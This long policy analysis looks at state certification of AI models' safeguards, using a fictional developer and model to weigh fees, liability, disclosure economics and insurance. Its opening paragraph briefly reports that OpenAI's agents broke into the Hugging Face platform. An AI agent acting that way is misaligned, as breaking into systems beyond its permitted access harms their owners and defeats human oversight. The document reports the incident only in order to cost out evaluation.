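The computing cost is the most uncertain of these figures. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. That is £300,000 at about $1.33 to the pound, and spending that much on computing for a certification test would raise the fee in the example to £575,000. The comparison gives only a rough idea of scale because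 investigating past conduct is a different job from certification testing, though both involve paying for AI models to read far more text than people could.

OpenAI supplied the credits for free. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the investigators warned that relying on these credits could weaken the investigation, and they also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A certifier could avoid both problems by buying its own computing and using another company's model to mark Tarn 2's answers.

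### A working precedent in encryption

Since the 1990s, the US and Canadian governments have jointly certified cryptographic modules, the parts of a phone, router or program that encrypt data. The standard is FIPS 140, and the current edition is FIPS 140-3. Government agencies in both countries accept certified modules for protecting sensitive information.

Private laboratories and the state divide the work. A company hires a laboratory approved by NIST's accreditation programme. The laboratory tests the module and sends its report to the validation programme, whose staff review it, ask the laboratory questions and issue the certificate. The laboratory and NIST each charge for their own part, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016).

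NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a full review in 2026, depending on the level of security, and can add up to $4,000 if a report is complex or badly prepared. An update costs $5,500, and many smaller changes cost $2,500. An AI certifier could set its fees the same way, with a cheap, quick route for small changes to a model. NIST issues a certificate only after it has received every fee. Its fees are a small part of the total cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including the laboratory and consultants, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

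Much of that time has been spent waiting. In May 2024 the government stage of a FIPS 140-3 validation was taking 728 days, up from 647 the previous October, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST introduced interim certificates that year. In conference slides, Lawlor (2025) judged that they had not shortened the timetable much, and estimated that the programme had about 15 people for 236 modules. NIST planned to examine only selected parts of simpler products and clear the queue by mid-2026.

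It missed that date but has made progress. The list grew to 295 modules in late June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), then fell to 217 in the August snapshot and 182 in November. Only 12 of the 174 modules displayed in November were still waiting for a reviewer, and eight of those had entered that stage within the past four weeks. Little of the earlier delay was actual work, as one Amazon module illustrates. It waited 329 days for a reviewer, then got through review and comments in 48, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

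Amazon could still sell a year-old encryption module, but a 329-day wait would outlast an AI model. The evaluator would therefore need to accept only as many applications as its staff can handle, or give each applicant a start date in advance. Billing also needs care, because NIST does not begin a review until the laboratory has paid. During the US government shutdown of October 2025, Lawlor noted, NIST's reviewers kept working but the staff who handle fees did not.

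### Whether the evaluators may charge

NIST can charge for this kind of work, as it already does for encryption. It justifies those fees in an annual budget exercise, and its budget office approves them. The Independent Offices Appropriations Act of 1952 also gives federal agencies a general power to charge for services that benefit the recipient. But the money goes to the Treasury unless Congress has let the agency keep it. Without that permission, every certificate would use up part of CAISSI's $10 million budget.

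AISI has no statute of its own and is part of a government department. A department can probably sell an optional service by contract, and under the Treasury's guidance, *Managing Public Money*, charges should normally cover the full cost. But Parliament usually authorises fees for public services by law, so a developer might argue that this fee was unauthorised. Legislation expressly allowing the fee would remove that doubt. A better reason to legislate is that the same law could settle who keeps the money and protect the evaluator from ministers.

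### Dependence on applicants' money

A certifier that depends on fees has a reason to please its customers. Anthropic acknowledged this when it hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. The company said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it for money.

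The danger of relying on fees depends on the evaluator's size. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, or about 15 a year. At £325,000 each, 15 certificates would bring in about £4.9 million, roughly 8% of AISI's £60 million a year. The same fees would add about $6.5 million to CAISI's $10 million, making up almost two-fifths of its income. If most applications came from two or three developers, losing one would mean cutting staff.

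The evaluator should collect the whole fee before testing and keep it whatever the result. The government should guarantee the certification team's budget for several years and pay the fees into a central fund, so that the team loses no money when it loses a customer. Developers could still try to influence the budget in other ways. ABC News reported that OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. That may well be good policy, but a certifier's budget shouldn't depend on an applicant's lobbying.

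### Testers who also advise

AISI currently helps developers improve their safeguards. If the specialist who advised a developer then assessed the repaired model, they would be judging their own advice. They might also know which attacks the repair was designed to stop and try those first.

Ending the advice would remove the conflict but make models less safe. AISI could instead have one team advise and another certify, and bar anyone who has advised Calder from working on its certificate for two years. The teams could share general research but not Calder's files. This would be awkward at a body of about 100 people, which may have only a handful of specialists in biological weapons. AISI might have to borrow testers from another government laboratory for some certificates.

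### Political direction

Ministers and presidents have reasons to care about a certificate, since a failure might embarrass a national champion and a pass might help a foreign rival. CAISI's recent history makes this a practical concern. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

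A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems, which closer management might solve. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports. AISI answers to ministers too, and its department has merged with the one responsible for promoting business.

A law could give the head of certification a fixed term, say that they can be dismissed only for stated causes, and require the certification body to publish every decision within a set number of days. Any message from a minister or the White House about a particular application should go on the public file. Ministers could still set the standards, which are properly a political choice, as long as they did so before anyone knew which models would pass.

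### Liability for a wrong certificate

Suppose the evaluator certifies Tarn 2's safeguards and someone then uses the model to hurt people. Courts have often protected governments from liability in comparable cases. In *Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court rejected claims over aircraft that the federal aviation regulator had certified, because the regulator's decision about how closely to inspect was a policy judgement. But in *Berkovitz* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Court held that officials who ignore a mandatory step have no such defence. So a detailed rulebook, while making an AI certificate more reliable, would also give claimants more grounds to sue.

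English courts distinguish between lost money and physical injury. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the buyer of a fishing boat lost a claim over a carelessly issued safety certificate, because the certificate was meant to protect people at sea, not buyers' investments. A year later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a light aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt in a crash. No court has applied either case to an AI model, but a hospital that bought Tarn 2 and had to replace it might get nothing from AISI, while an injured patient would have a better chance.

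Narrow wording on the certificate would help the evaluator, since the certificate can't easily mislead anyone about dangers it expressly excludes. Parliament or Congress could also shield the evaluator from liability for honest errors of judgement but keep it liable for skipping its own procedures, with the Treasury paying any damages. Complete immunity would cost taxpayers less but would remove one reason for the evaluator to be careful. Calder should remain liable for its own product in every case, because otherwise it could use the certificate to make the public pay for harm the product causes.

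### Paying clients and research

Fifteen certificates a year, each taking ten people four weeks, would need about 13 full-time staff. They would be a modest share of AISI's 100 but would include some of its best testers, and applications tied to release dates would always seem more urgent than research with no deadline. Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, has promoted a different arrangement with the American institute, in which the government helps design the tests, the company runs them, and developers choose whether to share the results. This saves the government from building a large testing operation, but developers could withhold bad results, which a certificate scheme would have to forbid.

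If the evaluator keeps the testing in-house, it could use the fees to hire a separate certification team, cap the hours that team may borrow from researchers, and make applicants wait when the cap is reached. It should also reserve some testers for models whose developers have not applied. Otherwise, applications would take up the time of the people best placed to examine those models.

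## Why a developer would pay for a certificate or stay away

Nothing obliges Calder to apply, so it will weigh what a certificate could earn against what a failure could cost. Let p be the chance that Tarn 2 passes, and B the extra profit from having a certificate. L is the loss if customers find out that Tarn 2 failed. C is the cost of applying, which Calder pays whatever the result: the fee, the sales it loses while it waits, and the risk of showing outsiders confidential information. If Calder cares only about expected profit, it should apply when

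pB − (1 − p)L − C > 0.

Rearranging gives p > (L + C) / (B + L). Suppose B is £20 million, L is £30 million and C is £2 million. Then p has to exceed 32/50, or 0.64, so Calder would not submit a model that it thought had a 60% chance of passing. Waiving the £325,000 fee, which is about a sixth of C, would lower the threshold only to 0.63. But if failures stayed secret, L would be zero, and Calder would apply with any chance above 0.10.

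Calder's staff could estimate p fairly well, since the standard is public and they could run similar tests first. Its managers might still be more cautious than the formula implies, because they would take the blame for a public failure and might get little credit for a pass. They would also worry about who reads the findings. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, rivals and anyone who wants to sue it. A risk that the company documented but did not address can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged, and a rival that says little avoids this problem.

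### What secrecy does to the numbers

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, the chances of passing range evenly from 0 to 1. If the evaluator publishes failures, developers submit the 36 models with chances above 0.64, and about 30 pass and six fail. If it keeps failures secret, they submit 90, and about 50 pass and 40 fail. Keeping failures secret therefore lets the evaluator examine 54 more models, many of them weak, and tell the developers what to fix.

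A hospital, though, now sees 50 models without certificates and can't tell the 40 that failed from the ten that nobody submitted. A developer whose model failed can let customers assume that it never applied. In a real market, some developers of good models would also stay out, perhaps because their customers don't ask for certificates, and this would make that assumption more plausible. When the evaluator publishes failures, the hospital at least knows that the developer of a model with no record chose not to have it tested.

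A reasonable compromise would be to keep a failure confidential unless Calder releases the failed version. Suppose developers can repair half of the failed models in time, and that repairs and a retest cost another £2 million. After a failure, Calder is equally likely to earn the £20 million or lose the £30 million, and it pays the extra £2 million either way. Its average loss is £7 million, which lowers the threshold to 9/27, or one third. Developers would submit about 67 of the 100 models, and no developer could sell a failed model in secret. The calculation assumes that customers don't mind seeing an earlier failure on the certificate, which may be optimistic.

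### Where the £20 million would come from

B is profit, not revenue. If a certificate won Calder £50 million of new contracts at a 40% margin, B would be £20 million.

Business customers would probably be the main reason for a developer to pay for a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI certification with SOC 2, an independent audit of how well a service company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 is voluntary, but it became close to compulsory without any law once large companies began to require it from their suppliers. They expect AI certificates to spread in the same way, though their paper comes from a body that advocates certification. In a survey they cite of 56 venture-capital investors, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors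 could rely on a certificate for some of that assessment, but those who agreed with the survey statement might not pay more for a certified company's shares.

Governments are buying more AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the US Congress's spending watchdog, federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. In March, NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre would work with the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's purchasing, on guidelines for testing AI before agencies deploy it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. Those plans don't call for a certificate, but an agency could give certified models extra points when it compares bids, which could raise B without the government paying developers directly.

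*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what smaller suppliers want. It draws on interviews with nine AI vendors and ten American public-sector staff about a questionnaire that vendors fill in for government buyers. The questionnaire comes from the GovAI Coalition, which began after vendors hesitated to answer one city's questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies attended the coalition's first meeting in November 2023, and it now has more than 600 public bodies.

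The interviewers asked vendors about a tiered badge for good answers to the questionnaire, and asked public-sector staff about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval". The paper doesn't report what either group thought, so the evidence on badges is indirect. Vendors treated the questionnaire largely as marketing, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Most supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their products apart. Public buyers already use SOC 2 and similar certificates as a rough guide to a supplier, but have nothing comparable for a model's behaviour. This suggests that vendors would want a badge, at least if they expected to earn it. But the vendors in the study had already joined a transparency scheme, so they were probably keener than most.

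The vendors were much less keen on publishing details. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that a competitor could use freedom-of-information law to get whatever a vendor told an agency. Of 39 completed questionnaires, 21 gave no performance results. Certification might suit these vendors better, because the evaluator could examine confidential evidence and publish only its conclusions. State evaluators are subject to freedom-of-information laws too, so the contract should identify what counts as commercially confidential.

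Many vendors also build their products on a larger developer's model and can't answer questions about how that model was made. If Calder certified Tarn 2, every company that built a product on it could point to the same certificate. Kuehnert and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but those companies might press Calder to apply, and their business may be worth more to Calder than any one hospital's.

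A certificate would have the greatest effect on the reputation of a little-known developer. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, cites the common view that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. A famous AI developer would gain less from a certificate and lose more from a public failure. If the gain (B) were £10 million and the loss (L) £60 million, it would need an 89% chance of passing for certification to be worthwhile. This is awkward for a government, because well-known companies make many of the models it most wants to test.

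A certificate might also reduce Calder's insurance premiums or help it defend a lawsuit, and either would add to B.

### When silence gives a seller away

If customers take the lack of a certificate as a bad sign, staying out also has a cost, which the formula so far leaves out. Suppose Calder would lose £10 million in sales by staying out. Applying then only has to be better than losing £10 million, so the threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.44. Some economists have argued that this pressure can be strong enough to make almost every seller disclose, a process known as unravelling.

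Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why a seller would disclose quality voluntarily. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, if the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number. This holds even with only one seller, because the pressure comes from buyers' suspicion, not from competitors.

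Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of evidence and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about it, so the salesman should reveal everything.

The argument holds only if the seller knows the product's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers must know that the seller has this information, notice when the seller doesn't disclose it, and work out why. They must also agree on which products are better and be willing to pay more for them.

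The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose three equally common kinds of model are worth 100, 60 and 20 to buyers, who can't tell them apart. If no developer discloses its model's quality, buyers will pay the average, 60. Developers of the best kind can get 100 by disclosing, so they do. The remaining models are now worth 40 on average, so developers of the middle kind disclose to get 60. Only the worst kind is left, and buyers pay 20 for it whether or not its developers disclose.

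Now suppose disclosure costs 25. The best developer still discloses, because 100 minus 25 leaves 75, more than the 60 it would get by keeping quiet. The middle developer would get 35 by disclosing and 40 by keeping quiet, so only the best model has a certificate.

The same cost also allows a second stable outcome. If buyers assume that a model is worth 20 whenever its developer stays silent, the middle developer does better to disclose and keep 35. Only the developer of the worst model then stays silent, so the buyers are right. Which outcome the market reaches depends on what buyers expect. If the cost were below 20, the middle developer would disclose in either case. If it were between 20 and 40, a large buyer such as a health service might move the market to the second, better outcome by announcing that it will treat uncertified models as the worst kind.

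The evaluator could also try a cheaper, rougher test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a theoretical paper, finds that a regulator who wants buyers to be well informed prefers a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier does, because more sellers then get certified. So buyers might learn more from a two-week test that 20 developers take than from a four-week test that five take. But the rougher test would also certify more unsafe models, and when the risk is biological weapons, that would outweigh the benefit of better-informed buyers.

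### Would buyers of AI notice, understand and care?

In practice, unravelling often stops early. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually didn't display their hygiene reports until the law required it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment that suggests one reason. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to respond. The informed players revealed good news and hid bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who hid bad news had predicted this lack of suspicion fairly accurately.

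Buyers of AI models would get very little feedback about the dangers that state evaluators study. A hospital that chose an uncertified model would probably never find out whether it could have helped someone make a weapon. The hospital might buy models for years without learning to distrust a developer's silence about certification. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence", which seems right here.

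Some buyers would notice a missing certificate but not know what it meant. Models can't be ranked on a single scale of safety. Tarn 2 might resist requests about viruses better than its rivals but be easier to misuse for hacking, so a buyer would have to know which certificate to ask for. One public official told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how the product would solve the agency's problem.

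Even a buyer who understands the certificate may not care about it. A company that requires SOC 2 is protecting its own data, but a hospital that buys Tarn 2 is no more exposed to a biological attack than one that bought another model, so it has little reason to pay extra for safeguards against one. Some customers would even prefer weaker safeguards, because the model would refuse fewer legitimate requests. Governments are the exception, since they also have to deal with the consequences of an attack. Unravelling therefore probably wouldn't lead many developers to seek a certificate like Tarn 2's. It is more likely to do so where the customer bears the harm, for example if the test covers whether an AI agent leaks files or breaks into systems it should leave alone.

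Developers may have reasons to keep quiet. Calder doesn't know everything about Tarn 2, because its tests can miss things, and a developer that knows its model is weak can stay silent and be taken for one that never checked. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that two rival sellers may both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because making their products easy to compare could start a price war. They also mention that no cigarette maker wanted to talk about long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because that would have put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer might be similarly reluctant to advertise that specialists needed 31 hours to get round its safeguards, since many customers don't know that the safeguards can be bypassed at all.

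A first certificate can also commit a developer to certifying later models. If Tarn 2 has one and Tarn 3 doesn't, customers will ask why. Calder might therefore decline to certify Tarn 2, even if it would easily pass, because Calder is unsure about Tarn 3.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

The opposite danger is that weak sellers are the ones who apply. TRUSTe, a private organisation, sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

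Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with test results from a company called SiteAdvisor for about half a million sites, the most popular according to a large American internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see which sites led to junk mail. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

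A seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

The opt-in formula helps explain why. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments, so p was high for nearly everyone. L was small, because TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years and decided that none of the 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. B was probably larger for a site that visitors had good reason to distrust. TRUSTe's income also came from the sites it certified, so refusing or expelling them would have cost it money.

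In January 1998 the seal had 28 members, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. The trend is only approximate, because Edelman judged the early members by how they behaved later. Edelman suggests that later members were able to profit from the reputation of the first ones because some users learn slowly. An AI certificate could become less reliable in the same way if the first applicants were careful developers and the evaluator then relaxed its standard to attract more applicants.

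Responding to the study before its final publication, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had needed to make changes first. Neither figure conflicts with Edelman's results, since a site can improve its privacy policy and still send junk mail. A better objection is that TRUSTe's privacy seal had no rules about spyware or the amount of email a site sent, so SiteAdvisor was testing for things the seal didn't cover. Edelman answers that users seem to treat such seals as a sign of good conduct in general. If that is right, users would misunderstand a narrow certificate for Tarn 2 in the same way. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

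A rival seal from BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and did better. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. The extra work kept the scheme small. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new ones. An AI evaluator would be closer to BBBOnLine than to TRUSTe because its own staff would test each model, and it would have far fewer products to evaluate. It could still end up with TRUSTe's problem if it allowed unlimited retakes or set a standard that almost any model could meet.

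### What Calder could say in an advertisement

Existing laws prohibit the most obvious abuses of a mark. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans traders from showing consumers a quality mark without authorisation. It also bans them from claiming that a public body has approved a product if it hasn't, or if they have broken the terms of its approval. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. Regulations from 2008 prohibit misleading advertising to businesses, which would matter more if Calder sells mainly to hospitals and companies.

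In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, including those made by certifiers. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised to make on its members, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case. Federal ethics rules generally stop officials from endorsing products but allow them to document that a product meets an agency's standards. A certificate for Tarn 2 could be allowed if it stated only that the model met the agency's standard and did not recommend it.

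These laws work less well against claims that are accurate but misleading, such as "tested by the government" in large letters. The rules for encryption products are more useful against such claims. A company that displays NIST's mark for a certified module must add a notice that the mark does not imply endorsement by NIST or by the American or Canadian government. Under the previous edition of the standard, a product that merely contained a certified module could carry the words "FIPS 140-2 Inside". A medical app built on Tarn 2 would need similar wording, because its makers might have connected the model to tools that the certificate excludes.

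The evaluator could also register its logo as a certification mark, a kind of trade mark for products that meet a standard. In Britain, the owner of such a mark must file rules on who may use it, what it certifies, and how the owner will test products and supervise the mark's use. Registration would let the evaluator sue a company that misused the logo, without waiting for another regulator to act.

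For Tarn 2, those rules should require Calder to print the version number, the danger the model was tested for and the expiry date beside the logo, with a link to the public register. They should ban the words "safe" and "government-approved" and stop Calder from using the logo with its other models or with the company's name. The evaluator could host the logo image on its own server, so that if it suspended the certificate, a suspension notice would replace the logo on every website the same day.

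Honest wording would make the certificate harder to sell, because "Version 2.0.3, biological misuse only, until 30 September 2027" will impress fewer customers than "government-approved". If the wording rules halved B to £10 million, the threshold for applying would rise from 0.64 to 0.80. The evaluator should accept that loss, because the lost £10 million would have come from customers who believed something untrue about the certificate. Public buyers could replace some of it by giving credit to bids that offer certified models.

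## What a certificate is worth to an insurer

Insurers might be better customers for a certificate than hospitals are. An insurer that misjudges Tarn 2 has to pay for the mistake, and it employs people who would read the certificate's exclusions as well as notice its logo. How much insurers would value a certificate depends on how they set their premiums.

### From a risk to a premium

An insurer's underwriters decide what to cover and at what price. To set the price, they multiply the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim times its size, by a loading that pays for staff, profit and the capital the insurer must hold in case of a bad year. Suppose Calder wants cover for a £50 million loss with a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is £1 million a year, and with a loading of 1.5 the premium is £1.5 million.

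If the insurer accepts a certificate as evidence that the chance is only 1.5%, the expected loss falls to £750,000 and the premium to £1.125 million. Calder saves £375,000, which is slightly more than the illustrative £325,000 fee but far less than the full £2 million cost of applying. With this saving added to the certificate's other benefits, the minimum chance of passing that would justify applying falls by less than one percentage point.

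A policy usually lasts a year, but Tarn 2's certificate expires after about six months. Paying the full fee twice would leave Calder £275,000 worse off. On a larger policy, with £200 million of cover, the same fall in risk would save £1.5 million.

The loading could also change. Part of it reflects the insurer's doubt about its own estimate, and good evidence can reduce that doubt without changing the estimate. If the chance stayed at 2% but the loading fell from 1.5 to 1.2, Calder would save £300,000. If both fell, it would save £600,000.

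Calder also gains if insurers charge uncertified developers more. Suppose the average chance of a loss is 2% across all developers, and 1.5% for the half with certificates. The other half must then have a 2.5% chance, and an insurer that works this out will charge them £1.875 million. The certificate is now worth £750,000 a year. The pressure towards unravelling is stronger with insurers than with hospitals, because insurers have much more reason to be suspicious.

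### Conditions, limits and disputes

Insurers have long relied on other people's inspections. Lloyd's Register published its first classification of ships' seaworthiness in 1764, and insurers used it to set premiums, according to Tech Monitor.

An insurer could go further than a discount and refuse to cover Calder without a certificate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the ways insurers can make customers more careful. But Tarn 2's certificate ends when Calder changes the model, so Calder might put off an urgent repair to avoid losing its insurance. The policy would need to give Calder a few weeks to have the repaired version tested.

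Instead of offering a discount, an insurer might respond to a certificate by raising its limit, the most it will pay, from £25 million to £50 million. That could matter more to a large developer, because large developers struggle to buy enough cover at any price.

After a loss, either side could use the certificate as evidence. Calder could show that it had paid for an independent test and met the standard. The insurer could reply that Calder knew its safeguards had failed after 31 hours, or that it had encouraged customers to connect Tarn 2 to tools the certificate excludes.

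Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and conditions reduce risk by more than this effect increases it. A test before release can't reveal whether Calder has become careless five months later, so an insurer would probably value the evaluator's monthly checks as much as the original certificate.

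### What insurers cover in 2026

Many American business policies cover AI by default because they were written before insurers considered excluding it. Insurers call this "silent AI" and are trying to end it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, made three optional exclusions available from January 2026. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The main clause of a narrower form, *Exclusion* (Insurance Services Office, 2025), makes no exception for tested models, so an insurer using it would have no reason to look at Calder's certificate.

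W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed a clause excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

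Those figures probably overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn so far. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies contain it. AIG, for example, filed one and said it had no current plans to use it. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

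Some British insurers are writing AI into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI, and cover depends on the answers. Customers could use a certificate to answer some of those questions.

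A few specialists sell separate AI policies. Munich Re's aiSure pays out if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so the insurer needs a reliable measurement before it can write the policy. Armilla covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer. According to CSIS, these specialist products pay at most $25 million to $50 million. Calder's £50 million is about $67 million, so Calder would need more than one insurer.

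The largest developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A safety test would not have reduced the settlement, because the case was about copyright.

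### AIUC-1, a certificate that comes with a policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has already tied a private certificate to insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, such as a voice assistant that handles a company's calls. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the company, told Fortune (2025) that agents meeting the standard could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

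The voice company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In August 2026 Lovable, whose agents write software, also became certified, with insurance from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) described corporate purchasing departments as the target. So the certificate may be worth more to Lovable in sales than in any savings on premiums.

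AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It has a reason to pass agents, because each pass can bring in a premium. Its founders answer that AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage, which TRUSTe never did when a website with its seal sent junk mail. That is a real advantage, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than the underwriters behind it. The scheme only launched in July 2025, so there is too little claims experience to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

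AIUC-1 covers risks that businesses already worry about. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. A state evaluator's certificate about biological weapons would cover almost none of these.

### Cyber Essentials and the careful firms that join it

Britain has combined a government certificate with insurance for twelve years. Cyber Essentials, launched in June 2014, sets out five basic protections against hacking. A company can certify itself by answering a questionnaire, or it can pay for Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds an independent technical audit, according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Both certificates last twelve months.

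Some certified organisations also get free cyber insurance. According to Ergos, a technology vendor, they must be based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, have a turnover under £20 million, certify the whole organisation and opt in. The cover runs for 12 months from certification, and CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover* directs holders to report incidents to the insurer AIG. An AI evaluator couldn't easily copy this offer, since a policy small enough to give away would be of little value to Calder.

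Free insurance hasn't made the scheme popular with small firms. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) counts 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026. Those issued to large employers equalled about 52% of the number of such employers, compared with only 1.4% for employers with fewer than ten staff. Large firms can't get the free insurance but are the most likely to certify, probably because their customers expect it.

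The government's main evidence that the scheme works comes from insurers. Feryal Clark, then the cybersecurity minister, said in 2024 that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim than others. Ergos reports 80% fewer claims. Either figure would justify a large discount, but neither shows that the certificate prevented any attacks, because careful firms may be more likely to apply.

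As an invented example, suppose careful firms have a 0.2% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 4.8% chance, and certification changes neither figure. If every certified firm is careful and the rest are half careful and half careless, the average chance is 0.2% for certified firms and 2.5% for the others. Certified firms are then 92% less likely to make a claim, only because no careless firms were certified.

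The example needs careless firms to be 24 times as likely to claim as careful ones, which seems too high, so the protections probably prevent some claims. Large firms are attractive targets and certify most often, which would make the scheme look worse than it is. But some small firms may forget that they have free insurance and never claim, which would make it look better than it is. A fairer test would offer free certification to a random half of a group of firms and compare the two halves' losses.

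To set prices, the insurer doesn't need to know whether certification makes firms careful or only identifies those that already are, because the certificate predicts claims equally well either way. The government does need to know, because it wants fewer successful attacks, and identifying careful firms doesn't by itself prevent any. If the insurer offers a large discount, though, careless firms would have a reason to fill in the questionnaire too, and the certificate would become a worse predictor of claims. Calder would find it harder to pass an AI evaluator's hands-on tests this way.

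### Too few claims to learn from

Cyber Essentials has tens of thousands of holders, while a state evaluator might certify 15 AI models a year. To tell a 1.5% yearly chance of loss from a 2% one at common statistical standards (95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), an insurer would need claims data from roughly 11,000 policy-years (one model insured for one year) each for certified and uncertified models. At 15 certificates a year, collecting that much data on certified models would take more than 700 years.

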